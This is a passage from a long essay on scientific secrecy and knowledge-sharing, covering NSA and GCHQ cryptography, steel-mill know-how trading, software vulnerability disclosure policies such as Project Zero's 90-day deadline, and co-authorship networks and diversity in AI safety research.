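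DES mixes parts of a secret key into the message in each of 16 rounds. A codebreaker who tries to follow a single message through all of them soon gets lost, because he doesn't know the key. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following the difference between two messages. DES adds the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If *a* and *b* are matching pieces of the two messages and *k* is the piece of key added to both, then

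(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

and the key has disappeared. The cipher then replaces each piece using a fixed table, and some differences going into a table make particular differences coming out more likely. In one example, a single output difference out of a possible 16 occurred for 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs, whereas an even spread would have given two. By linking likely differences over many rounds and testing enough messages, the codebreaker can work out the key.

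The IBM team knew this by 1974 and chose the tables to make such chains as unlikely as they could. After discussions with the NSA, they decided not to explain their choices, because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead in codebreaking.

Outsiders worked out differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1991. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers soon followed from Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988. In their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir added that they had learned of IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before the book went to the publisher. Their attack on DES needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker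 and encrypted on the victim's own machine, which Coppersmith reasonably regarded as infeasible.

### How far ahead were the insiders?

| Discovery | Secret work | Public work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption in principle | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | August 1976 at the latest | November 1976 | at least 3 months |
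| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | about 16 years |

Most of these lags are far longer than the half-year that a journal reader typically waited in the 1960s. A physicist who was not on the preprint lists eventually got the paper, but these outsiders had to repeat the discoveries themselves. Otherwise they would have waited until GCHQ released its papers, nearly 28 years after Ellis wrote his.

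The table can include only secrets that have come out, so it is weak evidence of the typical lag. Schneier pointed out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that nobody outside knew whether the NSA had found public-key encryption before the British told the agency about it. There may also be techniques that outsiders still haven't found.

The public researchers were much quicker to turn the idea into a working method. They took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's conference paper to RSA, while GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's note. Ellis could ask only colleagues with clearance for help with the number theory, whereas any mathematician who read the Stanford papers could try the problem. This is only one comparison, though, and GCHQ may not have tried as hard, because it had no rivals to beat and nobody there could become famous for solving it.

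### Threats and secrecy orders

American officials could keep their own work secret, but they had much less control over university research. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the professional society, which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing on cryptography might break arms export laws. Reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work. Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

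Hellman was due to present papers with two of his students at the society's symposium that October. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman, but "we can't go to jail for you". He advised against letting the students speak, partly because a long court case would be harder on them than on a professor with tenure. The students at first wanted to present anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman presented for them. The government took no action.

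Hellman had tried to avoid this sort of conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of research he should stay out of, but they would not tell him. Naming the areas would have revealed something about what the agency could do. Without a list, however, even a cooperative researcher could not comply.

The next dispute was over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. About six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the principles of his invention secret or risk two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no justification, end date or instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the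 engineers' that October.

The legal basis for stopping publication was also doubtful. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a nonbinding internal Justice Department memorandum which concluded that using the export rules to restrain papers before publication was unconstitutional. Inman explored a law to restrict cryptographic research, but the NSA's internal history describes his bill as "dead on arrival".

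The NSA also tried to influence which projects received money. It reviewed proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and approved one from Rivest. According to the internal history, the wording was so general that the reviewers missed the threat. Rivest used the money to develop RSA. In 1980 the NSA told the foundation that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. The foundation funded both men, but Adleman's grant required him to show it any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this wording for Rivest's grant as unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment.

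### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had obtained security clearance for the task.

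They instead recommended a trial in which authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would promptly return it, with explanations of any requested changes "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to comply, even after an appeal.

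Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about actual systems. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It found national security problems in two of them and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. The field had a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year, so authors were probably submitting more than a fifth of their work. These figures are good evidence that the review was light for those who took part, but they don't cover authors who stayed away or who dropped a topic because they expected trouble.

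The NSA had reservations too. It worried most that a single "blockbuster" paper might get through and do serious damage, but it also saw a danger in reviewing papers for security while journals were reviewing them for publication. Hellman had a similar doubt about compulsory controls, saying that researchers could "give 100 talks" before submitting anything. When a field shares its work informally, a check at the journal comes too late to keep much secret.

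Later accounts disagree about whether the scheme worked and whether it ended. Pierce judged it a failure in 1984 and wanted Congress to replace the export rules with a limited system of review. Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect. It found that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that there was apparently no lasting chilling effect on academic research. Inman and the council could both be right if most authors had stopped using the procedure but nobody had formally abolished it.

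### Strict controls on a few areas

The trial seemed to work for a small field with one expert agency. Wallerstein doubted that it would transfer easily to other sciences, because he thought the government would find it far harder in most of them to judge whether a particular paper was dangerous.

He was writing for a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel was studying whether the government should restrict scientific communication to stop the Soviet Union from acquiring American technology. In its 1982 report, the panel recommended strict controls on a few narrow areas and leaving other research open. It found that much technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication contributed little. It also argued that wider secrecy would slow American research enough to harm national security.

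President Reagan adopted much of this thinking in National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government had to classify it, and each agency had to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. A researcher would therefore know the rules when she began, unlike Davida, who found out about his only after he applied for a patent.

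Scientists mostly welcomed the directive. A *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone but warned that its value would depend on how officials used it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that the directive contained a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which could include the export law that Meyer had cited.

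Its definition of fundamental research is also partly circular. It covers work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and excludes proprietary research, so it protected openness where that was already normal. It would have done nothing about IBM's silence over differential cryptanalysis, and it wouldn't affect publication review in frontier labs today.

### What secrecy cost each side

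Outsiders' biggest disadvantage was probably that they designed and chose ciphers without knowing how to attack them. NTT's engineers might have made FEAL stronger if they had known what IBM knew. They learned about FEAL's weakness from the people who broke it. That was better than learning about it from a thief, but a company that had already installed the cipher would still have had to replace it.

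Secrecy also made it impossible to tell good advice from bad. IBM's silence about its tables protected users of DES, but the NSA's interests differed from theirs over the key. According to the agency's history, it tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise cut the search by a factor of 256. In 1979 Inman publicly called the allegation that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Stanford Magazine called this misleading at best, and the declassified account supports that judgment. Diffie and Hellman were right to be suspicious about the key, and those who suspected a trapdoor in the tables seem to have been wrong, but neither group could have settled the matter at the time.

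Outsiders got the credit, which is part of what researchers work for. Textbooks named the methods after the people who published them, and Ellis and Cocks got no public recognition for more than 20 years. Breit's committee had offered physicists better terms by promising to print their papers with the original dates.

The agencies missed ideas by working in secret. Schneier argued that the British didn't see that their invention could solve the problem of managing keys, and that digital signatures never occurred to them. A digital signature lets the owner of a private key mark a message so that anyone with the public key can check who sent it. His first point looks wrong, because Ellis begins his history with the armed forces' difficulty in managing keys. The second is more plausible. RSA uses the same operation to encrypt and decrypt, which makes signatures possible, but Ellis mentions this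 only as a way to simplify the equipment. The MIT team put signatures in the title of their paper. Military users could usually rely on a chain of command to tell them whom they were dealing with, so a closed group serving them had less reason to look for signatures than people thinking about business between strangers.

IBM's designers also had a blind spot, which linear cryptanalysis exposed in the early 1990s. This attack, developed by Mitsuru Matsui, looks for places where a cipher behaves almost like simple addition. The designers had made sure that no single output bit of a table behaved this way, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, they had not required the same of combinations of output bits. DES still resisted the attack fairly well, but it could have done better, and more outside readers of the design rules might have spotted the omission in the 1970s.

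What the agencies gained is harder to assess. If the NSA spent 16 years using differential cryptanalysis to read foreign messages, its successes may well still be secret, and they could have been worth more than everything listed here. The evidence about public research is clearer. Inman had feared that foreign governments would adopt the new encryption and the NSA would no longer be able to read their traffic. He later said the ideas had spread much more slowly than he expected and done less damage than he feared, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption.

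By 2014 he was as worried about weak commercial security as Hellman had been in the 1970s, and he mentioned the theft of part of the F-35 fighter jet's design. He told the magazine that if he were deciding again, he would have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

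## When do employees of rival organisations share what they know?

Rivals are often less secretive than IBM and the NSA were about differential cryptanalysis. In the 1980s, engineers at American steel firms regularly asked competitors for help with production problems, and often got it. A few years later, system administrators had to decide whom to tell about flaws in the software they all used. They tried closed mailing lists and open ones, and some eventually settled on keeping flaws secret for a fixed period.

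### Favours between steel mills

Steel minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. About 40 American companies ran minimills in the mid-1980s, and many competed for the same customers. Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, studied whether their engineers shared trade secrets. He published the results in 1987 and in a 1988 book chapter, *Cooperation Between Rivals*.

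He chose the four largest firms and picked six others at random from a published list. Managers at all ten, most of whom he interviewed by telephone, said their staff routinely traded know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct rivals. He also asked each firm if it knew of one that behaved differently, and this led him to an eleventh, Quanex, which didn't trade know-how. Quanex allowed no plant visits and felt it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed.

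Engineers got to know one another at conferences and elsewhere. When an engineer was stuck, he called a contact at another firm. The contact refused if the answer was vital to his company's position. Otherwise, he helped if the caller seemed likely to be useful to him later. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

Nobody kept count of favours, but people felt strongly that they had to return them. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much his firm told another depended on "what the other guy knows". Chaparral closed its plant to any firm that wouldn't let Chaparral's people into its own.

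The firms could keep a secret when they wanted to. For several years, one was the only minimill that could roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which made its sales department furious.

Von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their own firms' behaviour. Some said they tried to avoid trading with direct rivals, though they knew a friendly firm might pass the information on. So the interviews are good evidence that trading was normal in the industry, but not of how much valuable know-how reached competitors.

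Top managers at the minimills generally knew about the trading and approved of it. In some other industries, engineers traded more secretly. They had their own reasons to trade, since helping people at other firms can lead to a better job. An employee and her employer may disagree about which conversations are harmless, as OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 seem to have.

### What a secret is worth

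Von Hippel explained the trading with a simple model in which two firms each start with a different piece of know-how. A firm earns *R* from using a piece that both firms have, and an extra Δ*R* if the other firm doesn't have it. Both pieces have the same *R* and Δ*R*.

If both firms share, each can use two pieces but has neither to itself, so each earns 2*R*. If neither shares, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. If only one shares, it earns *R* and the other earns 2*R* + Δ*R*. Sharing is therefore better for both than silence when

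2*R* > *R* + Δ*R*, or *R* > Δ*R*.

In a single exchange, a firm always does better by Δ*R* if it keeps quiet, whatever the other does. As in David's analysis of rival scientists, they have a reason to share only if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each stops trading for good once the other refuses, and let *δ* be the chance, after any exchange, that there will be another. A firm that refuses gains Δ*R* now and loses *R* − Δ*R* in every later exchange, of which there would be *δ*/(1 − *δ*) on average. Sharing pays if

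(*R* − Δ*R*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > Δ*R*, which simplifies to *δ* > Δ*R*/*R*.

The table gives invented numbers for two cases from AI. The first is a safety method, such as a way to catch a model cheating in tests. The second is a competitive secret, such as a training technique that makes a company's model clearly better than its rivals'.

| What a company earns (illustration only) | Safety method: *R* = 10, Δ*R* = 2 | Competitive secret: *R* = 10, Δ*R* = 30 |
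|---|---|---|
| Both companies share | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | 12 | 40 |
| Only the other company shares | 22 | 50 |
| Only this company shares | 10 | 10 |

Both companies gain 8 by sharing the safety method, and a better than 20 per cent chance of dealing again is enough to keep them sharing. If they share the competitive secret, both lose 20, and future dealings can't make up for the loss. But something called a safety method can still have a large Δ*R*, as the commercial success of reinforcement learning from human feedback showed.

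Employees may share know-how with rivals at one time and withhold it at another. Aerospace engineers said that they traded freely in normal times, stopped when an important government contract was coming up, and started again once somebody had won it. An earlier version of the study, von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986), describes geologists at rival oil companies who often swapped data, but not about land due for auction within a few weeks. A competitor could normally have collected the data itself, but it had no time to do so before an auction.

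Sometimes a firm is better off if its rivals know what it knows. Chemical companies shared information about the hazards of dioxin, perhaps because an accident at one would have caused trouble for the others. Here Δ*R* is negative. If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is −3, a firm earns 10 from its own know-how by telling its rival and 7 by keeping quiet, so it should tell even a rival that will never share anything in return.

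Von Hippel had only anecdotes to test the model with. In pilot interviews, trading seemed common among aerospace firms and makers of waferboard, a wood product like plywood, but rare among makers of powdered metal parts and of an enzyme called klenow. He didn't measure *R* or Δ*R* in these industries, so the model can explain almost any pattern after the fact. The aerospace and oil cases are more convincing because the people and the know-how stayed the same while the value of secrecy changed.

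### Having nothing to offer

Suppose an engineer who knows nothing the others need asks one of them for help. If her firm competes with his, he loses Δ*R* by answering and gets nothing back. In the safety example, his 12 becomes 10. Even if the two firms don't compete, answering takes up his time. Everyone she calls has good reason to refuse, so she may get no help even though nobody wants to keep her out. She then learns less, so she has little to offer the next time.

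The steel engineers could judge a caller's expertise, and so their future value, from how subtle their questions were, and would recognise a beginner at once. A beginner may therefore not get the chance to explain what they do know.

Firms that know something, but less than the leaders, can have a similar problem. The 1986 version considers two firms that swap items of equal value. If one starts with 10 items and the other with 2, the leader has five times as much. After two swaps they have 12 and 4, and the leader has only three times as much. A leader that cares about its relative position may therefore refuse a trade that would benefit both. Von Hippel had come across several large firms, including IBM and Kraft, that seemed to discourage trading by their staff more than smaller competitors did. He also suggested a simpler reason, that these firms thought they already had all the know-how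 they needed.

The model leaves out ordinary kindness, and a helper with little to fear may not mind getting nothing back. Grimbledon, the defence laboratory in Collins's laser study, was far enough ahead to be generous, but nearly all the laboratories Collins visited preferred to get something in return.

Firms sometimes publish what they know, which would give the engineer access to it. The economist Robert Allen found that some English ironmasters between 1850 and 1875 publicly reported the designs of their furnaces and how well they worked, which he called "collective invention". Von Hippel suspected that the ironmasters had been trading privately and published only what was no longer worth trading. This is hard to check from written records, because they don't show what people held back.

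### A closed list for administrators

Information about a software flaw is awkward to share because the details that help an administrator protect a computer can also help an intruder break into it. Neil Gorsuch ran a mailing list about security holes in Unix, an operating system that many universities and companies used. In October 1989 he explained in *Security mailing list* (Gorsuch, 1989) that he wanted to warn administrators of serious dangers before these became common knowledge. He didn't believe in relying on secrecy for security, but he didn't want to send break-in methods to the whole world either, and he thought a closed list was an "excellent compromise".

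Members had to prove who they were, but they didn't have to offer anything in return. The typical member ran the computers at a large university or company, or worked on security for a large vendor, though Gorsuch made exceptions. Applicants had to write from the address of their site's registered contact, or ask Gorsuch to get in touch with that person. A message from the administrator's account on an ordinary workstation wasn't enough, because intruders could easily take over these machines. Gorsuch couldn't verify addresses on BITNET, the network that had given many academics email, so applicants who used it needed some other proof. He ran the list at his own expense, received hundreds of letters a week and refused to pay for long-distance calls to check credentials.

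These precautions were reasonable for a volunteer, but they made it easiest for people at big, well-documented sites to join. Someone who managed a few machines at a small college had the same security holes in his software but might learn about them only after an intruder did.

The list, known as Zardoz, was also a constant target for hackers who wanted its archive, according to a description quoted by the security specialist Alec Muffett in *At #DC4420 a few weeks ago I asked*. An intruder who obtained the archive would have known more about the security holes than the administrators Gorsuch had turned away. Closed lists survived despite this risk. In 2011, during discussions about replacing vendor-sec, a closed list for software vendors, the developer known as Solar Designer recalled Zardoz and said it was "the same tradeoff".

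### Bugtraq

The official alternative was to report a flaw to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which passed reports to vendors and issued public warnings. Many administrators thought this didn't work well. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could join. In *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994), he reminded members that the list was for detailed discussion of what security holes were, how to exploit them and how to fix them. The welcome message in aleph1's *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (1996) explicitly allowed programs that exploited a hole and accounts of how vendors had responded to reports. It contained no request that members give a vendor time to fix a flaw before posting it.

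An administrator at a small college could now read about a flaw as soon as one at a large university, but intruders could read about it too. Supporters of public disclosure argued that it made vendors produce fixes. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* adds that people had traded flaws in secret long before CERT existed, and that Bugtraq largely ended this because it made reporting a flaw so easy. That account is a recollection from years later, and it doesn't show how many sites outside the closed circles suffered break-ins that a warning would have prevented.

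Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, was a member of the Bugtraq mailing list and one of its best-informed critics. In November 1994 he told the list that a fix which followed a disclosure hadn't necessarily happened because of it. He agreed that most vendors could do better, and some much better, but he attributed their failings to mistakes and overwork. He accused many members of preferring "extortion" to constructive encouragement. He also denied hoarding secrets, writing that people almost never reported new bugs to him and that he passed on to the vendors any he heard about.

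His most serious point was that all the break-in scripts he could recall seeing in the previous 18 months had come from Bugtraq, including those captured from "clumsy crackers". The list was evidently giving some intruders their tools. But skilled intruders are harder to catch, so he couldn't tell from his sample how many others already had their own methods.

Some people later found Bugtraq too restrictive. After a company took it over, others started a more open list called Full-Disclosure in 2002, according to the trade publication eWeek.

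### Ninety days

Many researchers now report flaws to the vendor privately and publish later, but it is difficult to settle who should choose the publication date. If the vendor chooses, it can take as long as it likes. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, sets a deadline instead. The vendor has 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If it does, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the fix and then publishes the details. If it doesn't, the team publishes on day 90, unless the vendor promises to release one within another 14 days.

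If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 40, the details come out on day 70. If it needs the extra time and finishes on day 95, they come out by day 120. If it does nothing, they come out on day 90.

For more than a decade before they had deadlines, members of the team let vendors choose the date. Vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others. Delay is dangerous because attackers often find the same flaws independently.

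The obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it endangers innocent people. Google Project Zero answers that a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. This argument is weaker for simple flaws, and the team acknowledges that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work. It has also allowed exceptions, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed private for 216 days. But when attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to fix it.

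During the private period, the team normally refuses to tell other affected organisations about the flaw. It found that wider private sharing led to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Other Google staff don't normally see the reports early either, unless the flaw is in a Google product.

This leaves out companies that build products on somebody else's software. They may not know that they should be preparing for a fix, and their customers remain exposed until the companies pass it on. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish a notice within about a week of reporting each flaw. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Outsiders then know that a flaw exists, whom to ask about it and when they will find out more. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure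 Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change.

A deadline for fixing a software flaw is a credible threat only if the person who found the flaw can publish it without the vendor's permission. An engineer who finds a flaw in her own employer's software usually needs the employer's approval to publish it.

### Do vendors fix flaws sooner?

A few cases couldn't answer Spafford's objection that one event can follow another by chance. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, compiled records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to release a fix, and that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also fixed severe flaws sooner, and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT hadn't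 handled.

This is better evidence than a list of anecdotes, but flaws weren't disclosed at random, so those that became public may have differed in other ways. A faster fix also doesn't guarantee fewer break-ins. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to fix a secret flaw and 31 days to fix a public one. Users are exposed for about half as long, so immediate disclosure reduces total attacks before the fix only if attacks per day less than double. With a deadline, most of the pressure comes from the threat of publication, and a vendor that finishes in time can keep the flaw from being published before it is fixed.

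Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85 per cent) within the 90-day deadline and another 238 in the extra 14 days. The team also says that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, and they don't include similar flaws reported without a deadline, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

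Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page tracks more recent reports. By 3 November 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports. Vendors had fixed or otherwise closed 37 of them (80 per cent) on time and three late, and six were still open. Five of those six concerned Google's own products, including four that concerned its Pixel phones.

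## Does AI safety follow the same pattern?

The evidence that AI safety insiders learn of results before others do is indirect, because nobody records who heard about which result and when. By contrast, Google's Project Zero records when it reported each software flaw, so anyone can work out how long it kept the details private. There is more evidence about who works with whom in AI safety and how newcomers get in.

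### Do insiders hear earlier and work faster?

When safety researchers do publish, outsiders no longer have to wait for a journal. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Many alignment researchers post their findings first, or mainly, on LessWrong, an online forum where other members quickly discuss them. A student who knows nobody in the field can read such a post on the day it appears.

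The remaining head start comes from work that labs hold back, as Google DeepMind does under its embargo, or show to a few outsiders first, as OpenAI did with its draft on graders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from five AI companies and six leading American universities. It found some evidence of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep decline at DeepMind. It attributes this to competition and DeepMind's growing role in building products. However, the decline was in generative AI research as a whole, so safety papers may not have become rarer.

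It is much harder to say whether hearing news early makes insiders more productive. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of six universities, including Stanford and MIT. But these companies also have more money, more computers and their own models, so we can't tell how much of their influence comes from hearing news early.

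Personal contact more clearly saves time when people choose colleagues. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, recently vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail. He told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from the internet, but that with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". But this also gives an advantage to applicants he has already met.

### A connected field with a few bridges

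In *What holds AI safety together?*, two social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship in AI safety, using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single connected network, so a chain of co-authors linked almost any two of them.

A chain of co-authors can be long, though, and news may not travel along it. The papers averaged at least nine authors each, and one paper with dozens of authors links all of them. The students had also found many of the papers by searching for the work of prominent researchers, which tends to turn up people who are already connected.

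The frontier labs Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had more papers in the collection than any other institution, but they ranked well below the elite universities on a measure of how closely an institution is tied to other well-connected ones. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little joint work between companies and universities.

A few people with more than one affiliation, most of whom had changed sector in mid-career, connected much of the network. They made up less than 10 per cent of the authors but more than 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile for "betweenness", which measures how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two other people. Part of this result follows from how betweenness is calculated. Someone with only one paper in the collection will normally score zero, because all their co-authors are already linked to one another. Only people with several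 papers can score highly, and they have also had more chances to change employer between papers.

The students asked readers to check the collection, and several objected that it was too small. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the work of similar programmes might bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, and their trainees may list their university as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. The students agreed that this was possible and said they would look into it. Another reader noted that the collection reflected what a few forums and reading lists consider essential to the field, so people outside those circles were less likely to appear in it.

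The map is reasonable evidence that the best-known part of AI safety has a core linked by a few busy people, much like the groups that Price and Crane studied, but it can't show who was left out.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

AI ethics researchers study present harms such as biased decisions, and often work apart from safety researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label papers and authors as safety or ethics, and excluded authors with only one paper. In the resulting network, 83.1 per cent of co-author ties joined people in the same group. Among ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent.

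As with men's and women's contacts, these shares mean little without a baseline that accounts for group sizes. We can work out the baseline here from the three percentages. If there were 100 ties between the groups, there must have been about 277 within safety, since 277 is 73.5 per cent of 377, and about 214 within ethics. Together, 491 of the 591 ties would be within a group, which matches the reported 83.1 per cent.

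Each tie within safety gives two safety researchers a contact. Safety researchers therefore had 2 × 277 + 100 = 654 of the 1,182 contacts, or 55.3 per cent. If contacts had been paired at random, the share of ties within a group would have been

0.553² + 0.447² = 0.506.

So 83.1 per cent should be compared with about 51 per cent. On the homophily index, which runs from 0 for no homophily to 1, the result is

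(0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.66.

That separation is strong but probably overestimated. Authors got their labels from their papers, and co-authors share papers, so two people who have written only with each other will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with one where they shuffled the labels among authors and one where they rewired the ties at random. The real network was significantly more divided than either, but both tests break the link between a paper and its authors' labels. A fairer test would shuffle the topics of the papers and then label the authors from them.

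The headline figure also does not show a large middle group. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields. The percentages are consistent only if every tie counted was within safety, within ethics, or between the two, so the calculation must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to one field.

The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from having a few very busy authors, whatever they work on. Distance gives slightly better evidence of a divide, since 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

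Researchers themselves describe a similar divide. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across disciplines than those who studied governance or AI's effects on society. But 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area. The study recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the communities together, so it probably under-represents researchers who never cross the divide.

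Two groups can be separate without either excluding the other. A researcher looking for deception inside a neural network may have little reason to write a paper with someone studying bias in hiring. The separation matters more if it keeps useful methods from people who need them. One interviewee said it was hard to connect researchers who wanted to study how people use AI with those who already knew how to do such studies.

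### How newcomers get in

Shared beliefs help people enter AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) argue that the field's forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold together a community shaped by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job at a technology company and later realises how much influence the community has gained.

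A student group is an easier way into the field than a private mailing list because students need no reputation to join. But it may appeal mostly to those who already like the ideas. Some academics were suspicious of the field. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The study by Ahmed and colleagues explains how a shared outlook could act as a filter, but it doesn't compare how equally able people with different outlooks fared.

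Admission to the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, depends more directly on existing members. According to Transformer, a researcher has to gain "significant trust" from them, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. She can earn that trust without knowing anyone beforehand by posting good work on LessWrong. But she has to write where the members read, and probably in a style they're willing to read. A professor who publishes only at conferences could do excellent work and still not qualify.

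ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications grew about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. MATS gives some newcomers the contacts they lack, but it turns most applicants away. This makes other routes more important, and those may depend on whom the applicant knows. Some junior researchers told Bo and colleagues that they built their networks by contacting strangers or through student communities.

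### Women in AI safety

Women make up a smaller share of AI safety than of AI as a whole. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports nine men for every woman among about 125 alignment researchers. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) puts women at 22 per cent of the AI and machine learning workforce. At that rate, the survey would have had 27 or 28 women instead of 12 or 13. The respondents may not have been typical, but the gap is large for a sample of that size.

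More recent figures cover AI hiring generally. Women made up 26 per cent of hires into American AI jobs in 2025, according to LinkedIn data in WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), but only 18 per cent of those hired as a "member of technical staff", a title that OpenAI uses for its researchers and engineers.

As with the Gordon conferences, judging whether selection was fair requires knowing who applied. In the winter of 2023–24, women were about 18 per cent of applicants to MATS and 20 per cent of those admitted, so there is no sign that they lost out at that stage. Women were about 8 per cent of the mentors. By the summer of 2024, their share of applicants had risen to about 28 per cent.

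These figures suggest that the imbalance may be shrinking among newcomers, but they cover only one programme and can't show why fewer women applied. Women might have heard about it less often, or found the field less welcoming. Women already in a field can also feel restricted in what they work on. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with human subjects because colleagues might think she was doing "'woman' research".

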